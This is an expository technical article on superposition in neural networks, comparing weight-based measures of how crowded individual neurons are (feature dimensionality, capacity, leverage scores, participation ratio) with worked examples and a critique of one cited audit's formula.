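# Measuring superposition and feature crowding in single neurons from their weights

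## Neurons, features and the weights between them

An artificial neural network turns one list of numbers into another in a series of steps called layers. Its neurons are the units of its hidden layers, which lie between the input and the output. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain trained networks by their parts, would be easier if every neuron represented one recognisable thing. Some neurons do, and are called monosemantic. For example, certain neurons in image models respond to curves and little else. Many others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, and monosemantic neurons seem to be rare in large language models. The best-known explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the idea that a network represents more properties of its input than it has neurons, so the properties have to share neurons.

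A neuron is informally called crowded when several properties share it. Researchers have tried to make this idea precise using only the network's weights, the numbers learned in training and fixed afterwards. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) point out in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* that analyzing weights avoids both the bias that a choice of example texts can introduce and the computation needed to run the model on many of them. Crowding can be calculated from weights in several ways, and these may give different answers about which neurons are crowded.

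### What a neuron reads and what it writes

A neuron has a vector of input weights, a vector of output weights and an activation function. It multiplies each incoming number by the corresponding input weight and adds up the products, so the input weights determine what makes it respond. The activation function then transforms that sum. In theoretical work this function is usually ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The neuron multiplies its output weights by the result and adds the product to the layer's output, so these weights determine the effect of its response.

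Today's language models are transformers. They alternate attention layers, which move information between positions in a text, with multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which contain the neurons. Most of these neurons are gated. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) names Llama, OLMo and Gemma among the model families that use them. A gated neuron has two input vectors, $w_{gate}$ and $w_{in}$, and its activation on an input $x$ is $\sigma(w_{gate}\cdot x)\,(w_{in}\cdot x)$, where $\sigma$ is the activation function. A third vector, $w_{out}$, carries the output. A gated neuron's weights are therefore three vectors, and a crowding score for one does not necessarily apply to the other two.

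### Features and feature directions

Features are the properties that neurons respond to, such as "text is French" or "the image contains a dog", but the term is hard to define precisely. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, the paper on which most work on this subject builds, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which makes "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat", and that seems wrong. The second counts only properties that people understand, which excludes any that a network may have discovered but people have not. The third, which they preferred, counts a property as a feature if a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to it. They admitted that this definition is slightly circular. None of the three yields a list of features for a real model, and a count of features per neuron can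 only be as good as the list used to make it.

Given a list, the usual assumption is that each feature has a direction. Write $h$ for the vector of hidden activations, one number per neuron. The linear representation hypothesis, in the form that Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, give it, holds that

$$h \approx \sum_i x_i\, w_i ,$$

where $x_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ on the current input and $w_i$ is a fixed vector, the feature direction. The hypothesis need not hold for every concept. Days of the week, for instance, appear in some models as a circle in a plane, which no single direction captures. Measures of crowding need it only for the features that they count.

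### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues avoided the missing list by inventing the features. Their input is a vector $x$ with $n$ entries, one per feature. Each entry is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Sparsity imitates the world, where most words in a text have nothing to do with any particular person or topic. A matrix $W$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, $m$ smaller than $n$, squeezes the features into $m$ hidden numbers, and the same matrix, transposed, tries to get them back:

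$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b).$$

Here $b$ is a vector of biases. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to make $\sum_i I_i (x_i - x'_i)^2$ small, where the importance $I_i$ says how much an error on feature $i$ costs. Column $i$ of $W$ is the feature direction $w_i$, so multiplying out gives the reading of one feature:

$$x'_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\|w_i\|^2 x_i + \sum_{j\neq i} (w_i\cdot w_j)\,x_j + b_i\Big).$$

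The first term is the signal. The sum is interference, the contribution of other active features whose directions overlap with $w_i$. It is zero for every input only if $w_i$ is orthogonal to all the other directions, and an $m$-dimensional space can contain at most $m$ mutually orthogonal directions.

Without the final ReLU, the trained model keeps the $m$ most important features and drops the rest, however sparse they are. With the ReLU, the outcome depends on sparsity. The paper's smallest illustration has five features of unequal importance and only two dimensions. When the features are active all the time, the two most important get a dimension each and the other three are dropped. At 80 per cent sparsity, the model keeps four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it keeps all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

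The ReLU makes superposition worthwhile because it removes one kind of error. When only one feature is active, every feature whose direction overlaps negatively with it gets a reading below zero, which the ReLU corrects to zero. A negative bias lets the ReLU also remove errors from small positive overlaps. The remaining errors come mostly from features that are active together, which is rare when features are sparse.

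### Columns and rows

Column $i$ of $W$ has one entry per neuron and describes how feature $i$ is spread over the layer. Row $k$ has one entry per feature and describes what neuron $k$ responds to, since $h_k = \sum_i W_{ki}x_i$. The entry $W_{ki}$, where the row and column meet, is the loading of feature $i$ on neuron $k$.

Feature dimensionality, the share of a dimension that a feature has to itself, is computed from the columns of $W$. It depends on the dot products between feature directions, which make up the matrix $W^{T}W$. This matrix has a row and a column for every feature but none for neurons. Counting the features that load on a neuron instead uses that neuron's row of $W$. Elhage and colleagues drew each neuron as a stack of blocks, one per weight, so a polysemantic neuron is a stack with more than one block. Assessing a neuron with a column-based quantity requires converting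 it to a value for that neuron, for instance by averaging over the features that load on it. The geometry does not determine how to do this conversion, and most of the disagreement between measures starts there.

One of the two readings implies the other. The dot product of two columns is a sum over neurons, and each term is the product of the two features' loadings on one neuron. The sum can be nonzero only if at least one neuron carries both features, so overlapping features always share a neuron. Features that share a neuron do not necessarily overlap, because the terms can cancel.

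### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

The smallest case of such cancellation has two features and two neurons. Begin with a neuron for each feature, so that $W$ is the identity matrix, and turn both feature directions by 45 degrees:

$$W = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both features now load on both neurons, with a strength of about 0.71. Each neuron's row therefore has two nonzero weights, which makes the neuron polysemantic. But the dot product of the columns is $-\tfrac12+\tfrac12 = 0$, so the features do not overlap, and turning the hidden vector back by 45 degrees recovers both exactly, whatever their values. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use this case in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, to argue that polysemantic responses depend on the coordinate system, while rotation does not change the overlaps between directions.

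For that reason, their definition of superposition, which comes from Prieto and colleagues, does not mention neurons. A set of features is in superposition if every feature in the set has a nonzero dot product with some other feature in the set, and a single decoder can recover all of them to within a stated tolerance. The rotated pair fails the first condition. The second excludes directions that overlap so much that the features' values can't be recovered.

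An example from the survey meets both. Two features share one neuron with loadings $+1$ and $-1$, so $h = x_1 - x_2$, and each feature is independently on with probability $p$. A decoder that reads feature 1 as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and feature 2 as $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$ errs only when both are on. It explains a fraction $1 - p/(1-p)$ of each feature's variance, which is about 0.95 when $p$ is 0.05. The best linear decoder explains at most half, however sparse the features are. Whether these two features are "recoverable", and so whether they are in superposition, depends on which decoders one allows.

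Elhage and colleagues use a different test, under which a layer is in superposition if it represents more features than it has dimensions. The two tests can give different results, since two features may overlap even in a layer with more dimensions than features. The number of features also matters in practice for interpretability. If there are no more features than neurons and the feature directions are orthogonal, some rotation gives each feature its own axis, and the problem is to find that rotation. If there are more features than neurons, no such rotation exists, and classical techniques such as principal component analysis cannot list all the features because they return at most $m$ directions.

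It is still unclear how much of the polysemanticity in real networks comes from superposition. Training can also produce polysemantic neurons even when neurons are not scarce, and Shi and colleagues found no measurement of how much each cause contributes in a trained model. Observations of polysemanticity also need careful interpretation. Shi and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and others in which the inputs that most activate a random direction formed a coherent pattern about as often as those that most activate a neuron.

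### Why a score per neuron needs a nonlinearity

A rotation leaves the features intact, so the neurons' axes don't matter in the toy model as described so far. Replacing $W$ with $OW$, where $O$ is any orthogonal matrix (a rotation or a reflection), changes the rows but not the model's output on any input, because $(OW)^{T}(OW) = W^{T}W$. For example, the identity matrix and its 45-degree rotation give the same outputs, but a count by rows gives one feature per neuron for the first and two for the second. The count therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

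An activation function that acts on each hidden number separately removes this freedom. For example, ReLU turns the hidden vector $(1, -1)$ into $(1, 0)$. If the vector is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes $(\sqrt2, 0)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives $(1, -1)$. The result depends on whether the rotation comes first, so the axes on which ReLU acts are special. Elhage and colleagues call such axes a privileged basis and use the word "neuron" only for axes of this kind. *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* (2026) describes activation functions that have no preferred axes, and in a network built from them a score per neuron would again be meaningless.

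Two changes to the weights still leave the network's function unchanged. The first is reordering the neurons, which works because an elementwise activation commutes with a permutation. A proof in *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) relies on this fact. The second, which applies to ReLU and similar functions, is multiplying a neuron's input weights by a positive number and dividing its output weights by the same number. This rescaling can change column measures. If we double the second row of the rotated matrix above and halve the second neuron's output weights, the columns become $(1,2)/\sqrt2$ and $(-1,2)/\sqrt2$, whose dot product is 1.5. Two orthogonal features now overlap, although the network behaves identically. This problem does not arise in the toy model, because it uses one matrix for both input and output. In networks with separate output weights, an overlap computed from input weights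 alone means little until one has fixed the scale of each neuron.

A transformer contains both situations. Its residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to, has no elementwise activation acting on it. In *QuaRot*, Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024) rotated this stream in trained Llama models with a Hadamard matrix, whose entries are $+1$ and $-1$ up to a common factor and whose columns are orthogonal. They adjusted the weights to compensate, and the output stayed the same. They did this to compress the models, since the rotation spreads out a few very large coordinates that are hard to store in 4 bits. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that reading weights $W_{in}Q^{T}$ applied to a rotated vector $Qx$ give $W_{in}x$, so the rotation $Q$ is removed before the activation function acts, and the output weights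 restore it afterwards. To rotate the neurons' activations inside the MLP layer, Ashkboos and colleagues had to add an operation after the activation function, which the model carries out every time it runs.

In trained models, the coordinates of the residual stream turn out to be special after all. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) investigated why in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. They ruled out layer normalization and rounding error as causes and tentatively attributed the effect to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales its steps separately for each parameter. *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer* illustrates this with an experiment that rotates the parameter space before training and rotates it back afterward. The rotation changes the model that Adam produces but not the one that plain gradient descent produces.

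In a privileged basis it makes sense to ask what a neuron represents, but the neuron may represent more than one feature. When Elhage and colleagues put a ReLU on the hidden layer of their toy model, with ten features and five neurons, they got monosemantic neurons at low sparsity, polysemantic ones at high sparsity, and sometimes both in one model. These were the best of a thousand training runs at each setting, and they warned that the toy model bypasses its hidden ReLU where possible. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLP neurons in real models are as sparse a basis as the dictionaries learned by sparse autoencoders, which are trained to rewrite activations as a few active entries from a long list of directions. About a hundred neurons were enough to control a language model's behaviour on a test of subject–verb agreement.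 The neuron axes are therefore meaningful in trained language models, but this result does not show how many other features those hundred neurons represent.

### The five-neuron example

The matrix below has five neurons (rows) and six features (columns), which is small enough to compare measures by hand. Its weights are made up for illustration.

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}
\tfrac12 & \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 & 0 & 0\\
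\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 & \tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 & 0 & 0\\
\tfrac12 & \tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 & 0 & 0\\
\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 & \tfrac12 & 0 & 0\\
0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 & -1
\end{pmatrix}$$

The upper left block is a 4×4 Hadamard matrix divided by 2. It is a larger version of the 45-degree case, in which features 1 to 4 each load on all of neurons 1 to 4 and their directions are orthogonal. Features 5 and 6 load only on neuron 5, in opposite directions, and no other feature loads on it.

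With this matrix and all biases at zero, the toy model recovers any mixture of features 1 to 4 exactly. For example, if only feature 1 is active, with value 1, the hidden vector is $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12,0)$ and the model returns 1 for feature 1 and zero for the rest. If only feature 5 is active, with value 1, the model recovers it too, because the reading of feature 6 is $-1$ and the ReLU sets it to zero. But if features 5 and 6 are active at the same strength, they cancel in neuron 5 and the model loses both.

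By the counting test, the whole layer is in superposition because it has six features in five dimensions. By the survey's definition, only features 5 and 6 are in superposition, and only if they are sparse enough for a nonlinear decoder to recover them. Features 1 to 4 do not qualify because they do not overlap with any other feature.

The hidden layer in this example is linear because a ReLU would erase feature 6, whose only loading is negative. The axes of a linear layer are not privileged, so a rotation could give features 1 to 4 a neuron each. The example treats the five axes as neurons by stipulation, as if an activation function that lets both signs through were applied to them later. This is plausible because the activation of a gated neuron can take either sign.

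Neurons 1 to 4 each carry four features that never interfere with one another, while neuron 5 carries two features that cancel whenever they are equally active. A reader would call the first four neurons crowded based on the rows, but the fifth based on the columns.

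## How much of a dimension each feature gets

A layer with $m$ neurons has $m$ dimensions to divide among its features. Elhage and colleagues measured each feature's share with a quantity they called feature dimensionality. Let $u_i = w_i/\|w_i\|$ be the unit vector along the direction of feature $i$. Then

$$D_i = \frac{\|w_i\|^2}{\sum_j (u_i\cdot w_j)^2}.$$

The numerator measures how strongly the layer represents the feature. The denominator adds up how far every feature's direction, including $w_i$ itself, extends along $u_i$. The term for $w_i$ contributes $\|w_i\|^2$, so $D_i$ is 1 if no other direction overlaps with $w_i$, and any overlap lowers it. If the layer does not represent the feature, $w_i$ is zero and the ratio is undefined, so $D_i$ is set to 0 by convention.

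In the same year, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, defined the capacity of a feature as

$$C_i = \frac{(w_i\cdot w_i)^2}{\sum_j (w_i\cdot w_j)^2}.$$

As Shi and colleagues point out, multiplying the numerator and denominator of $D_i$ by $\|w_i\|^2$ gives $C_i$. The two are the same quantity, so anything proved about capacity also holds for dimensionality.

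Scherlis and colleagues also gave $D_i$ a statistical meaning. Suppose the features are uncorrelated and have variance 1, and a linear decoder reads feature $i$ as $w_i\cdot h$, which is the toy model's reading without the bias and the ReLU. The variance of this reading is $\sum_j (w_i\cdot w_j)^2$, of which $\|w_i\|^4$ comes from feature $i$. So $D_i$ is the fraction of the variance that comes from feature $i$, and if a feature has half a dimension, half the variance of its reading is interference from other features.

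This interpretation assumes that no ReLU follows the reading. Two features with loadings $+1$ and $-1$ on a single neuron each have a dimensionality of 1/2 no matter how rarely they are active, but a decoder with a ReLU recovers them almost completely when they are sparse. Dimensionality depends only on the directions, so it can't measure how much harm the overlaps do on real inputs.

### Values for common arrangements

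For features of length 1, $D_i = 1/(1+s)$, where $s$ is the sum of the squared overlaps with the other features. In an antipodal pair, where two features point in opposite directions, the overlap is $-1$ and each feature gets $1/(1+1) = 1/2$. In an equilateral triangle, each direction is at 120 degrees to the other two, so both overlaps are $-1/2$ and each feature gets $1/(1+\tfrac14+\tfrac14) = 2/3$. In a regular pentagon, each direction is at 72 degrees to two others, with squared overlaps of about 0.095 each, and at 144 degrees to the remaining two, with squared overlaps of about 0.655 each. The four squared overlaps add up to 1.5, so each feature gets $1/2.5 = 2/5$.

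| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Sum of squared overlaps with the others | $D_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature alone | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 1/3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 3/2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 5/3 | 3/8 |

In each of these arrangements, $D_i$ is the number of dimensions divided by the number of features. This shortcut fails when the features are not all in equivalent positions. For example, a triangular bipyramid has five features in three dimensions, arranged as a triangle and an antipodal pair perpendicular to it. Each feature in the triangle gets 2/3 of a dimension and each in the pair gets 1/2, rather than all five getting 3/5, though the total is still 3.

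A feature's dimensionality depends on its length as well as its angle to other features. If two features share one dimension with lengths 1 and $a$, their dimensionalities are $1/(1+a^2)$ and $a^2/(1+a^2)$. With $a = 1/2$, the longer one gets 4/5 of the dimension and the shorter one 1/5.

### Plateaus in the toy model

Elhage and colleagues trained their toy model with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, at many levels of sparsity. They first plotted an average for the whole layer,

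$$D^* = \frac{m}{\|W\|_F^2},$$

where $\|W\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of all the weights, or equivalently of the squared lengths of all the feature directions. In this model a feature's squared length is close to 1 if the model represents the feature and close to 0 if it does not. The sum is then roughly the number of features represented, and $D^*$ is the number of dimensions per feature. As sparsity increased, $D^*$ did not fall smoothly. It stayed near 1 and then, over a wide range of sparsity, near 1/2. When the researchers inspected the weights on the second plateau, they found antipodal pairs.

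Plotting $D_i$ for every feature revealed more plateaus. The values clustered at 3/4, 2/3, 1/2, 2/5 and 3/8, which correspond to the shapes in the table, and at 0 for features the model had not learned. There was no visible cluster at 1. The researchers attributed this to the setup, explaining that when features are dense and equally important, the model represents arbitrary mixtures of them as readily as the features themselves.

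It is doubtful that trained language models have such plateaus. Elhage and colleagues thought the pattern was probably at least partly specific to their toy model, and it is cleanest when all features are alike. In a model with five features in two dimensions, they varied how often one feature was active. This stretched the pentagon and moved the dimensionalities away from 2/5. When that feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the model dropped it and arranged the other four in two antipodal pairs. Features of real text differ greatly in frequency and importance, so their dimensionalities are probably spread over a range of values.

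The layer average also has the problem that it depends on the scale of the weights. In the five-neuron example, the six feature directions have length 1, so $D^* = 5/6$. This equals the mean of the six dimensionalities, since features 1 to 4 are orthogonal to all the others and get 1 each, while the antipodal features 5 and 6 get 1/2 each. Doubling every weight leaves all the $D_i$ unchanged but lowers $D^*$ to 5/24. $D^*$ therefore measures dimensions per feature only where training keeps the lengths near 1. The toy model's reconstruction task does this approximately, but the pentagon's directions are somewhat longer than 1 to compensate for a negative bias. Averaging $D_i$ over the represented features avoids the problem.

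### Which features get a whole dimension

The dimensionalities in a layer add up to at most $m$, so a larger share for one feature generally leaves less for others. Scherlis and colleagues treated this total as a fixed amount to be divided among the features. At the minimum of the loss, a small increase in share must reduce the loss equally for every feature whose share is strictly between 0 and 1, because otherwise moving some of one feature's share to another would reduce the loss further. A feature gets a whole dimension if even the last small increase reduces the loss by more than this common amount, and nothing if even the first reduces it by less. If each further increase reduces the loss by more than the one before, no feature ends up with a fraction of a dimension and there is no superposition.

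To find out when fractions occur, they solved a small model exactly. The target is $y = \sum_i v_i x_i^2$, where $v_i$ is the importance of feature $i$, and the network computes $\sum_k h_k^2 + b$ from $h = Wx$. The features are independent, with mean 0, variance 1 and kurtosis $K = E[x_i^4]$, which is large for variables that are usually near zero and occasionally far from it. With the best choice of $b$, the expected squared error is

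$$(K-1)\sum_i \big(\|w_i\|^2 - v_i\big)^2 + 2\sum_{i\neq j}(w_i\cdot w_j)^2 .$$

The first sum is the error in the features' own contributions. The second comes from products $x_ix_j$ that appear in the network's output but not in the target. For a fixed $i$, the squared overlaps in the second sum add up to $\|w_i\|^4(1/D_i - 1)$. All the interference therefore enters the loss through the dimensionalities, which makes the best allocation easy to compute. For $K > 3$ it is

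$$D_i = \frac{K-1}{K-3}\cdot\frac{v_i}{\tau} - \frac{2}{K-3},$$

cut off at 0 and 1, with the threshold $\tau$ chosen so that the total is $m$. A feature gets a whole dimension if its importance is at least $\tau$, and nothing if its importance is at most $2\tau/(K-1)$. Those in between share. When $K$ is below 3, sharing never pays, and the $m$ most important features get one dimension each.

Sparsity matters in this model because it raises the kurtosis. A feature that is active with probability $p$, and whose value when active is uniformly distributed around zero, has $K = 9/(5p)$, so it can share a dimension if it is active less than 60 per cent of the time. At $p = 0.05$ the kurtosis is 36, and all features whose importance lies between $2\tau/35$ and $\tau$ share dimensions, a range of more than seventeen to one. With six such features and three neurons, if five of the features are equally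 important, the sixth needs about 2.3 times their importance to get its own dimension, and it is not represented at all only if its importance falls below about 0.09 times theirs.

Scherlis and colleagues note that the budget argument works for any measure of capacity, provided that more capacity never increases the loss and every allocation within the budget is achievable. The argument explains why important features tend to get dimensions to themselves, but it is not a reason to prefer $D_i$ to other measures with these properties.

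Features that share dimensions are also arranged differently in different models. In the model of Elhage and colleagues, they often form small groups, commonly antipodal pairs, with each group orthogonal to the rest. In the quadratic model, they all form a single large group. Scherlis and colleagues also found that, with six features in three dimensions, the Elhage model, unlike the quadratic model, keeps features in superposition even when they are orders of magnitude more important than the rest.

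If the features form small groups, some choice of axes gives each neuron only a few features, whereas if they form one large group, neurons have many features each under any choice of axes. Two layers can have similar dimensionalities and still differ in how few features per neuron are possible.

### Why the shares add up to at most $m$

Scherlis and colleagues proved the bound on the total. A shorter proof comes from Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, who use the frame operator

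$$F = WW^{T} = \sum_j w_jw_j^{T}.$$

This matrix has a row and a column for each neuron, and reordering the features does not change it. Since $\sum_j (w_i\cdot w_j)^2 = w_i^{T}Fw_i$, the dimensionality of a nonzero feature is

$$D_i = \frac{\|w_i\|^4}{w_i^{T}Fw_i}.$$

Let $F^{+}$ be the pseudoinverse of $F$, which inverts $F$ on the space that the feature directions span and sends everything orthogonal to that space to zero. Because $w_i$ lies in that space, $\|w_i\|^2$ is the dot product of $F^{1/2}w_i$ and $(F^{+})^{1/2}w_i$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which a squared dot product is at most the product of the two squared lengths, then gives

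$$\|w_i\|^4 \le (w_i^{T}Fw_i)(w_i^{T}F^{+}w_i), \qquad\text{so}\qquad D_i \le w_i^{T}F^{+}w_i .$$

Adding up over all features gives

$$\sum_i D_i \le \mathrm{tr}(W^{T}F^{+}W) = \mathrm{tr}(F^{+}F) = \mathrm{rank}(W) \le m .$$

The second-to-last step holds because $F^{+}F$ is the projection onto the span of the features, and the trace of a projection is the dimension of the space it projects onto.

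The upper limit on each share, $w_i^{T}F^{+}w_i$, is known in statistics as a leverage score. Scherlis and colleagues proposed it as an alternative definition of capacity. The leverage scores always add up to the rank of $W$, whereas the $D_i$ may add up to less. For example, two features of length 1 at an angle of 60 degrees have a dot product of 1/2, so each has a dimensionality of $1/(1+\tfrac14) = 0.8$, for a total of 1.6 in a plane. Their leverage scores are 1 each, for a total of 2. A linear decoder can separate these two features perfectly, but it must read each along a direction orthogonal to the other instead of along the feature's own direction. The choice between the two measures therefore depends on how later layers read the features. Scherlis and colleagues left open which would be more useful in realistic models.

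Equality in Cauchy–Schwarz requires $F^{1/2}w_i$ and $(F^{+})^{1/2}w_i$ to be parallel. Multiplying both by $F^{1/2}$ gives $Fw_i = \lambda w_i$, so $w_i$ is an eigenvector of $F$ and the feature's dimensionality is $\|w_i\|^2/\lambda$. If the dimensionalities sum to the full rank, every $w_i$ must be an eigenvector. Features with different eigenvalues are then orthogonal, and those with the same eigenvalue $\lambda$ form a tight frame, a set of vectors that covers its subspace evenly. This means that $\sum w_iw_i^{T}$ over those features is $\lambda$ times the identity on that subspace.

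Ivanov and colleagues illustrate this with five concepts in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in a plane, while heads and tails point in opposite directions along a line perpendicular to it. The eigenvalues of $F$ are 3/2 for the plane and 2 for the line, and their reciprocals give the shares, 2/3 and 1/2. In the five-neuron example, $F$ is diagonal with entries 1, 1, 1, 1 and 2. Features 1 to 4 belong to the eigenvalue 1 and have a share of 1 each, while features 5 and 6 belong to the eigenvalue 2 and have a share of 1/2 each. The shares add up to 5, the maximum for five neurons.

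When a feature spreads over several eigenspaces, Ivanov and colleagues record the fraction of its squared length that lies in each one. They call this distribution the feature's spectral measure. The average eigenvalue under this distribution replaces $\lambda$ in the formula for $D_i$. The distribution also shows which groups the feature interacts with, which $D_i$ alone does not.

Scherlis and colleagues classified fully used layers before this spectral theory was developed. They proved that the matrices of these layers consist, up to rotation and reordering, of blocks that each spread their features evenly over a separate subspace. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) attributes tight frames to the work on capacity and orthogonal combinations of them to the work on dimensionality. Capacity and dimensionality are the same measure, so these results describe the same optimum,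 and a single tight frame is the case with one block.

Ivanov and colleagues provide evidence that trained toy models use nearly all their dimensions. They trained 3,200 models with 1,024 features each, between 16 and 512 dimensions, and sparsity from 0 to 99 per cent. The features' dimensionalities added up to nearly $m$ throughout. The small shortfall was largest at high sparsity, where a few features spread over several eigenspaces. All the models had equally important and equally sparse features, and the researchers stress that they have verified full use of the dimensions only in toy models. The frame operator can be computed for any weight matrix, but measuring feature dimensionalities in a language model would first require knowing which directions are features.

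### Features with very short directions

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) audits sparse autoencoders, beginning by retraining the toy model. Bal argues that feature dimensionality, because it is a ratio, can hide how small its parts are. In Bal's example, two features of length 1 lie along the axes of a plane, and a third has direction $w_3 = (10^{-6}, 10^{-6})$. Bal states that the third feature has a dimensionality of exactly 1 even though the layer barely represents it.

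The standard definition gives a very different value. The overlap of $w_3$ with each of the other features is $10^{-6}$, and its squared length is $2\times10^{-12}$, so

$$D_3 = \frac{(2\times10^{-12})^2}{10^{-12}+10^{-12}+(2\times10^{-12})^2} \approx 2\times10^{-12}.$$

Bal's printed formula has $w_i$ in the denominator where the definition has the unit vector $u_i$. Without that normalisation the result is indeed 1 to eleven decimal places. The printed formula equals $D_i/\|w_i\|^2$, so it matches the definition only for features of length 1. It can also exceed 1, the definition's maximum. For example, a feature of length 1/2 with no overlaps scores 4.

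The same discrepancy seems to affect Bal's experiments. For 160 features in 20 dimensions with no sparsity, Bal reports a single peak of dimensionalities at 1 and classifies every feature as having its own dimension. This is impossible under the standard definition, because the 160 dimensionalities add up to at most 20 and so average at most 1/8. The printed formula, however, gives 1 for every feature whenever $F$ is the identity matrix, which happens when the features fill the 20 dimensions evenly and their squared lengths average 1/8. Bal therefore probably calculated the reported values without the normalisation.

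If so, one of the audit's findings looks less surprising. At 99 per cent sparsity, Bal found that the same 160 features had dimensionalities of about 0.08, below the cut-off of 0.1 for possibly missing features, although their squared lengths averaged 1.40. Bal took this for a third regime, "diffuse sharing", besides dedicated dimensions and antipodal pairs. Multiplying 0.08 by 1.40 gives a corrected dimensionality of about 0.11, which is above the cut-off. Across all 160 features, that adds up to about 18 of the 20 available dimensions, close to the full use that Ivanov and colleagues observed. An even split would give each feature 0.125 of a dimension, or eight features per dimension.

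Bal also shows that an undertrained model can look crowded. With 20 features and 20 dimensions, every feature should get its own dimension, but at 99 per cent sparsity about 82 per cent of the features appeared to be in superposition after 1,500 training steps, and none did after 8,000. Very sparse features appear in few training batches, so the model learns them slowly.

A blind spot does remain for a feature that is tiny and orthogonal to all the others. In three dimensions, put $w_3 = (0, 0, 10^{-6})$ beside two features along the other axes. No other direction overlaps with it, so $D_3 = 1$, exactly as for a feature a million times longer. This requires a direction that the other features leave unused. If they span the whole space, and the smallest eigenvalue of their own frame operator is $\lambda_{\min}$, then

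$$D_i \le \frac{\|w_i\|^2}{\|w_i\|^2+\lambda_{\min}},$$

which goes to zero as $w_i$ shrinks. The problem should therefore be rare in layers with many more features than dimensions and more common in layers with room to spare. Bal's recommendation to check the length of each direction alongside its dimensionality is sound, although the printed example does not demonstrate the need for it.

### From features to neurons

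A simple way to turn dimensionality into a score for neuron $k$, offered as an illustration and not as an established measure, is to average the $D_i$ with the squared loadings as weights:

$$\bar D_k = \frac{\sum_i W_{ki}^2\,D_i}{\sum_i W_{ki}^2}.$$

In the five-neuron example, neurons 1 to 4 carry only features with a dimensionality of 1, so each scores 1. Only neuron 5 is crowded by this measure. It carries two features with a dimensionality of 1/2 each, so it scores 1/2.

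Rotating the axes changes these scores but leaves every $D_i$ unchanged. If we rotate the axes of neurons 4 and 5 by 45 degrees in their common plane, each of the two new neurons carries all six features and scores 2/3. The average therefore needs a privileged basis, as does any score for a neuron.

Even with fixed axes, a neuron can have a low score when no features overlap at that neuron, because the average counts a feature's interference at every neuron the feature uses, wherever the interference arises. Suppose feature A has the direction $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and feature B the direction $(0,1)$. Their squared overlap is 1/2, so both have a dimensionality of 2/3. Neuron 1 is monosemantic, since it carries only feature A, but it still scores 2/3 because feature A overlaps with feature B at neuron 2.

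Rescaling neurons in a ReLU network can also change their scores without changing the network's behaviour. In the rotated pair of orthogonal features, doubling one neuron's input weights lowers both features' dimensionalities from 1 to about 0.74, which lowers both neurons' scores. Comparing neurons by this average therefore requires a rule for setting their scales.

A high score is also ambiguous, because neurons with different numbers of features can have the same score. A neuron with a single feature scores 1 if that feature overlaps with no others, but neurons 1 to 4 also score 1 with four features each. Telling these cases apart requires counting the features in the neuron's row of $W$.

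## How many features load on one neuron

The simplest way to count the features on neuron $k$ is to count the nonzero entries in row $k$ of $W$. Trained weights are rarely exactly zero, however, so this count is often close to the total number of features. A more useful count gives small loadings less weight than large ones. One such count is the neuron's spread,

$$s_k = \frac{\big(\sum_i W_{ki}^2\big)^2}{\sum_i W_{ki}^4},$$

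a formula that physicists know as a participation ratio. If a single feature loads on the neuron with strength $a$, the numerator and denominator are both $a^4$, so the spread is 1. If $q$ features load with equal strength $a$, the numerator is $(qa^2)^2$ and the denominator is $qa^4$, so the spread is $q$. Unequal loadings give a value between 1 and the number of nonzero loadings, usually not a whole number.

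Let $p_i = W_{ki}^2/\sum_j W_{kj}^2$ be feature $i$'s share of the squared loadings. If the features are uncorrelated and have variance 1, $p_i$ is the fraction of the variance of $h_k$ that comes from feature $i$. The spread is $1/\sum_i p_i^2$, the reciprocal of the probability that two independent draws with probabilities $p_i$ pick the same feature.

In the five-neuron example, neurons 1 to 4 each have four loadings of size 1/2. Their squares add up to 1 and their fourth powers to 1/4, so the spread is $1^2/(1/4) = 4$. Neuron 5 has loadings 1 and $-1$, whose squares and fourth powers each add up to 2, so its spread is $2^2/2 = 2$. Neurons 1 to 4 are therefore more crowded than neuron 5 by this measure. Averaging feature dimensionality over each neuron's features gave the opposite order.

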